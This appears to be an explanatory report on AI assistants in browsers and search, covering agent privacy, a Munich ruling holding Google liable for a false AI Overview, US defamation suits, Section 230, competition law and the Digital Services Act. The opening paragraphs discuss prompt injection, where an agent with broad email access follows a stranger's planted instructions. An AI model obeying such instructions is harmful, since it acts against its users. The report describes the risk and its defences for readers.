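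No company seems to have published a test of how often people approve a harmful action when an agent asks. Such a test would be easy to run with a made-up inbox and would show how much confirmations protect users. Companies still rely on users to watch what the agent does. When Atlas launched, Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both asked users to do this and that serious risks remained. Anthropic still warns that prompt injections are the biggest risk of using Claude in Chrome.

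The best protection for users is to give the agent less access, which works even when nobody is watching what it does. OpenAI recommended running Atlas's agent signed out of websites unless the task required an account. Microsoft suggests deleting cookies first or using a new browser profile, and advises against using Copilot for banking or medical records. OpenAI also recommends narrow requests, because an agent told to deal with all of someone's email has far more freedom to follow a stranger's instructions than one told to find a train ticket.

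This advice removes much of the product's appeal. An agent without access to the user's accounts can compare hotels but can't change a booking. For now that is a reasonable trade for most people, who can complete the last step themselves in a minute.

### What leaves the user's device

The large models behind these assistants run on the companies' own computers, so an assistant usually has to send a page's content there to summarize it or act on it. McNeal describes Google's auto browse as a cloud-based tool. Microsoft says that Copilot's actions "run locally in your browser", which refers to the clicking and typing. It also says that Copilot takes screenshots of the pages it works on and saves them with the conversation.

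Microsoft keeps these screenshots for up to 30 days unless the user deletes the conversation sooner, and says it doesn't use them for training. Copilot stops taking them when the user takes control, so a card number the user types then shouldn't appear in one. Copilot can also use other tabs open in the same window. A screenshot of an inbox may contain messages from people who never agreed to have them captured or stored.

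Chen and colleagues' collection shows what a company can keep. The researchers could study over a million pages that a browser agent had read only because somebody had stored them. They removed personal details with an automatic tool, had a model replace names and addresses with invented ones, and had people inspect about a tenth of the rewritten pages. These are sensible precautions, and the research makes agents safer. But many people who ask an agent to read a page probably don't expect a research team to work with a copy of it.

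Browsing history is a separate problem, because a browser can send a page's address without its content. On 27 November 2026 two Californians sued Perplexity over this. Bot Mutiny's *Class Action Says Perplexity's Comet Browser Sent Page URLs* (2026) describes their claim that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited and an identifier for the device, even after they had switched off its access to their history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) adds their claim that this happened even when they weren't using the assistant.

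A full address can reveal sensitive information, since the address of a results page often contains what the person searched for, such as the name of a disease. The plaintiffs want to represent other Comet users, but no court has tested their claims, and the complaint doesn't include Perplexity's side. An expert could fairly easily check whether Comet sends the addresses by recording the browser's traffic. It would be harder to decide whether the setting misled people, since that depends on what Perplexity told them the setting would switch off.

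## Who is responsible for a false AI answer

If a newspaper falsely accuses a company of fraud, the company can sue the newspaper. A false accusation in an AI Overview may not appear on any of the cited pages, which leaves the company with nobody to sue except Google. In May 2026 a German court ruled against Google in such a case, but American courts have not yet decided one.

### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

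On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of the Munich online bookshop Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests after the shop's name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and steps readers could take in response. A search six days later produced another overview with similar accusations.

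Judging by the evidence in court, the model had confused the shop with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and never mentioned the shop or its owners.

The shop belongs to a publishing group with 12 brands. The group and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Some later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, but the publishers still wanted a court order. On 28 May they largely won, in the judgment cited as LG München I (2026).

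### Why the court called it Google's own statement

German courts are stricter with a company that makes an unlawful statement than with one that only helps spread it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the courts have long put search engines in the second group, where a company is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned in 2018 that people need search engines to use the internet at all, and that a search engine can't check every page it lists.

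The Munich judges decided that these reasons don't apply to an AI Overview. The overview answered a question, arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice. Most importantly, it connected the publishers with the dubious companies, which none of the linked pages did. In PPC Land's English translation, the court called such overviews "independent, new, and substantive statements". It added that a list of links already makes the internet usable, so people don't need overviews the way they need search. Google can also check an overview against the pages it draws on without contacting anyone who wrote them.

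The court's most persuasive argument is that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishers would have no remedy against a false claim that exists only because Google's system put it together. They couldn't sue the law firm, because its article was about someone else. Google could refuse to act, because nobody can see at a glance whether two companies are connected.

However, checking an overview against its sources would prevent only some of these cases, because an overview could match its sources and still be unlawful. Google pointed to negative customer reviews, which may have been the source of some claims, such as the claim that the shop ignored written inquiries. The court still required Google to prove those claims, and held that reviews by unknown users were not proof.

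### Why the links did not protect Google

Google argued that the links showed readers where the information came from, and that people know not to trust AI text blindly. The overview carried the label "Overview with AI" and a menu with more information, but the court found nothing in it to suggest the answer might be unreliable.

The judges compared the overview to a magazine cover. A publisher can be liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside gives the truth. The court also said that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. That point is weaker, since people find weather forecasts useful while knowing that some are wrong. Still, the court's view fits the evidence that people seldom open the links inside an overview.

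The ruling leaves open whether a prominent warning would have changed the result. The lack of one counted against Google, but the judges also wrote that being able to disprove a statement does not generally excuse it.

### What the court ordered

The court prohibited eight claims about the publishing group and seven about its subsidiary. It could fine Google up to €250,000 for each violation and could also order the detention of its managers. Google must pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers had asked for an interim injunction, so they received no damages. The court refused Google's request to limit the order to Germany.

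The publishers lost on two points. One overview had stated that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. They also wanted the court to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions in an unethical way, but neither overview contained it. The court would not hold Google liable for a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

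Google argued that the original text no longer appeared. The court replied that the old claims could return because overviews vary. This variation also makes the court's order difficult to comply with. A newspaper can delete an article, but Google has to either stop a model from generating a claim again or withhold overviews on searches about these companies.

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes Google's reply that the case concerns "specific and narrow" errors, not how overviews work in general. The error was narrow, but the court's reasoning would cover any damaging claim that an overview adds to its sources. Google said in June that it would appeal, and Connor noted for the broadcaster DW that the ruling was not yet final. No decision on an appeal seems to have followed. German law doesn't allow interim cases to go to the Federal Court of Justice, so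 this one can go no further than Munich's higher regional court.

### A different view from Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached a different conclusion about the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that AI Overviews and AI Mode listed cheap imitations when people asked for "scent twins" of its brands. It argued that Google was using its trade marks unlawfully.

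Under EU law a company uses a trade mark only if it controls that use and makes it part of its own commercial communication. The Berlin judges decided that Google did neither. They wrote that a reasonably attentive user recognizes an overview as a summary of search results, even without a disclaimer, and that the overview's content depends on what others have published.

The two rulings are partly compatible. The Berlin court had to decide whether Google was promoting perfume, while the Munich court had to decide who had made an accusation. The perfume lists also came from existing websites, whereas no website had accused the publishers. But the judges disagreed about whether ordinary users take an overview to be Google's own statement, which is a question of fact. Neither court cited a survey or an experiment on it. Researchers could settle much of it by showing people a false overview and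 asking them who made the claim.

The patent and trade mark law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), finds the Berlin approach more realistic. It also notes that an EU code of practice on AI-generated content does not treat AI companies as the authors of everything their models produce. The code is weak support for the Berlin approach because it is not binding and covers transparency, not who is responsible for a false accusation.

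The Berlin decision makes it look premature to say, as Vetrugno does, that German courts are converging on liability. Vetrugno lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm alongside Munich's. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may give the first authoritative answer, although the Hamm case rests on unfair-competition law.

### Fewer answers or blander ones

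Some critics expect companies to respond to liability by withdrawing their products. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that no company can guarantee that every AI answer is right, and suggests that Google might remove overviews in Germany. Companies that offer only a chatbot have no list of links to show instead, so they might leave the country. The article also cites security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that liability could make many uses of AI agents unprofitable.

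The Munich judgment is so far a weak reason to withdraw. It imposed no damages, and Google would face a fine only if it repeated a prohibited claim. The judges also considered requiring Google to check an overview only after a complaint, but they didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. Grünecker expects complaint handling to matter more in practice than authorship. Google can also withhold overviews for some searches, as it did for the liver tests.

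Blander answers are more likely. The simplest precaution would be for Google to show no overview when someone searches for a company's name together with "scam". That would protect honest companies, but customers of dishonest ones would no longer see a warning at the top of the page. The rule on proof adds to this risk, because a company that treats its customers badly could object to an overview, and Google would struggle to verify what anonymous reviewers had written.

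People could still find the reviews among the ordinary results, where the more lenient rule for search engines applies, so they would mostly lose convenience. Google might also reduce its risk by attributing complaints to a particular review site instead of answering "Yes", although the Munich court did not rule on that kind of overview.

### Defamation suits in the United States

The closest American case concerns Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the contractor's sales staff noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. The government had never sued the company, but some of these customers had read on Google that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River sued Google in a state court in March 2025. As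 in the Munich case, the company says none of the sources Google cited contained the claim.

*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the case as stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River does not seem to be a public figure and can name customers who left, including one with a $150,000 contract. The company claims it lost $24.7 million in 2024 and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It will have to show that the overviews caused these losses, since people also cancel solar contracts for other reasons.

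Google tried to move the case to a federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts. Twenty-one months after Wolf River sued, no court seems to have ruled on the defamation claim itself. The Munich publishers got their injunction about four months after the first false overview, but a win for Wolf River could cost Google far more.

Public figures face a harder test, because they must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice is one of the issues in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), which concerns Google's chatbots, not its overviews. The activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 statements from August to October 2025 in which Google's AI tools accused him of sexual assault, a shooting and other offences. He says he first alerted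 Google to false statements in December 2023, which should help him argue that the company knew of the problem.

In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case. This was a modest victory for Starbuck, because Delaware allows a case to continue if success is reasonably conceivable, and the judge expressly avoided the new questions that AI raises. Some of Starbuck's evidence is weak. He alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, but that number came from Google's AI, and Google replied that he could hardly rely on a system he accuses of inventing facts. Google's own records would be much better evidence of who saw the statements.

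Warnings may protect companies more in the United States than in Germany. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely connected with embezzlement. One reason was that ChatGPT had warned users that it could make mistakes. But the journalist who received the answer soon realized it was false, so the ruling is a poor guide to cases where customers believed an overview and cancelled a contract.

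### Whether Section 230 covers AI answers

American internet companies have a defence that could end many of these cases early. Section 230 of a 1996 law forbids treating them as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If an ordinary search result links to a defamatory article, the other provider is the website, so the injured person has to sue the website instead of Google.

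The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If an overview contains an invented lawsuit, Google seems to be the only party that created that information. If the overview accurately paraphrases a defamatory article, Google can argue that the information came from the article. The outcome could therefore depend on whether a cited page supports the claim, which the audits of AI Overviews measured for other reasons.

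The law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. People have debated for years whether the section should protect social media companies that choose which posts to show. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) treats AI Overviews as a simpler case.

Google did not use this defence when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's case. It disputed the damages, actual malice, and whether anyone had received the statements, and it accepted for the purposes of its request that AI text can be defamatory. Google might have had tactical reasons for leaving the defence out, so the omission is weak evidence that the company considers it hopeless. No American court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers an AI Overview.

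### Publishers and competition law

Defamation law can't help a newspaper whose article an AI overview summarizes correctly. The newspaper's complaint is that Google uses its work and keeps the reader on Google's own page. Competition law is a more likely remedy, because publishers can't easily refuse to let Google use their work. Radsch argues that Google, unlike other AI companies, can use the work of publishers who need to stay in its search index.

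In September 2025 the American judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google illegally monopolized search, declined to require Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI products. He had heard from no publisher and wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch argues that the randomized experiment on clicks now provides the evidence, though too late for that case. The experiment is good evidence of lost visits, but it doesn't show that an opt-out would bring them back.

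In March 2026, Mehta also dismissed a lawsuit by two owners of local newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) reports that the owners lacked standing and had not plausibly alleged that Google has monopoly power in online news. A publisher that loses readers to a search monopoly may therefore have no case that an American court will hear.

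Regulators elsewhere don't need to wait for a publisher to sue:

- The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode.
- Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google's search business a special status in October 2025 that allows it to set rules for the company. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews.
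- Brazil's competition authority, CADE, has opened an investigation over payment to publishers.

In November 2026 Radsch described all three authorities, and India's, as still examining Google's AI search.

An opt-out could also make AI answers worse, because Google's model will have poorer material to summarize if careful newspapers withdraw and leave it with less careful websites. Regulators therefore have a reason to consider payment as well, and to measure the accuracy of overviews before and after any change.

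### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act limits the liability of companies that store or transmit other people's content. The Munich court decided that Google couldn't use this protection because the overview was Google's own content. The court also noted that the Act lets courts order a company to stop a violation even when the protection applies. A higher court could therefore still issue an injunction if it decided that the overview wasn't Google's own content, but the publishers would then have to meet the stricter conditions for suing a search engine.

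The Act also places duties on search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. It designated Google Search in April 2023. Google must assess the serious risks of its service every year, including risks to public health, public debate and media pluralism, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. AI Overviews are part of Google Search, so these duties should cover them.

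ChatGPT is harder to classify because it combines web search with a general chatbot. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But however many users a service has, the extra duties don't begin until four months after the Commission designates it.

These duties are broad but vague. The Act sets no maximum error rate for AI answers, and a company can meet its obligations even if many of its answers are wrong. The EU's separate AI Act did not help the Munich publishers either, because the court found that it gave them, at most, the right to complain to a regulator.

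### Which problems the rules can reach

Most of these rules have no effect until someone brings a case, and many of the problems researchers have measured have no obvious claimant.

| Problem | Most relevant rule | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation against a company or person | Defamation law | The company or person |
| Fewer visits to websites | Competition law | Publishers and competition authorities |
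| Misleading health summary | Digital Services Act | Mainly the European Commission |
| Narrower range of sources or views | Digital Services Act | Mainly the European Commission |
| True claim with a link that does not support it | None that clearly applies | Usually nobody |

The liver-test answer named no one, so nobody could sue for defamation. A patient who became ill could try to sue for the injury, but would have to prove which overview they saw, that they relied on it, and that an earlier appointment would have made a difference. Few people keep a copy of a search result, and the text may be different the next day. The charities that found the mistake had no injury of their own to sue over.

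People can bring a claim over a health answer if it threatens their business. In the Frankfurt case on Vetrugno's list, a group of doctors objected to an overview about a cosmetic operation. The court accepted that a false overview could break competition law, but rejected the doctors' request because it did not find this one false. Patients who are misled about their own blood tests have no such business to protect.

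A narrow range of sources is even harder to challenge in court, since a one-sided summary may contain no false statement. The Digital Services Act at least requires Google to consider such effects. It also allows approved researchers to request data from the largest search engines to study these effects, which could give outsiders their first direct record of which answers people in Europe saw.
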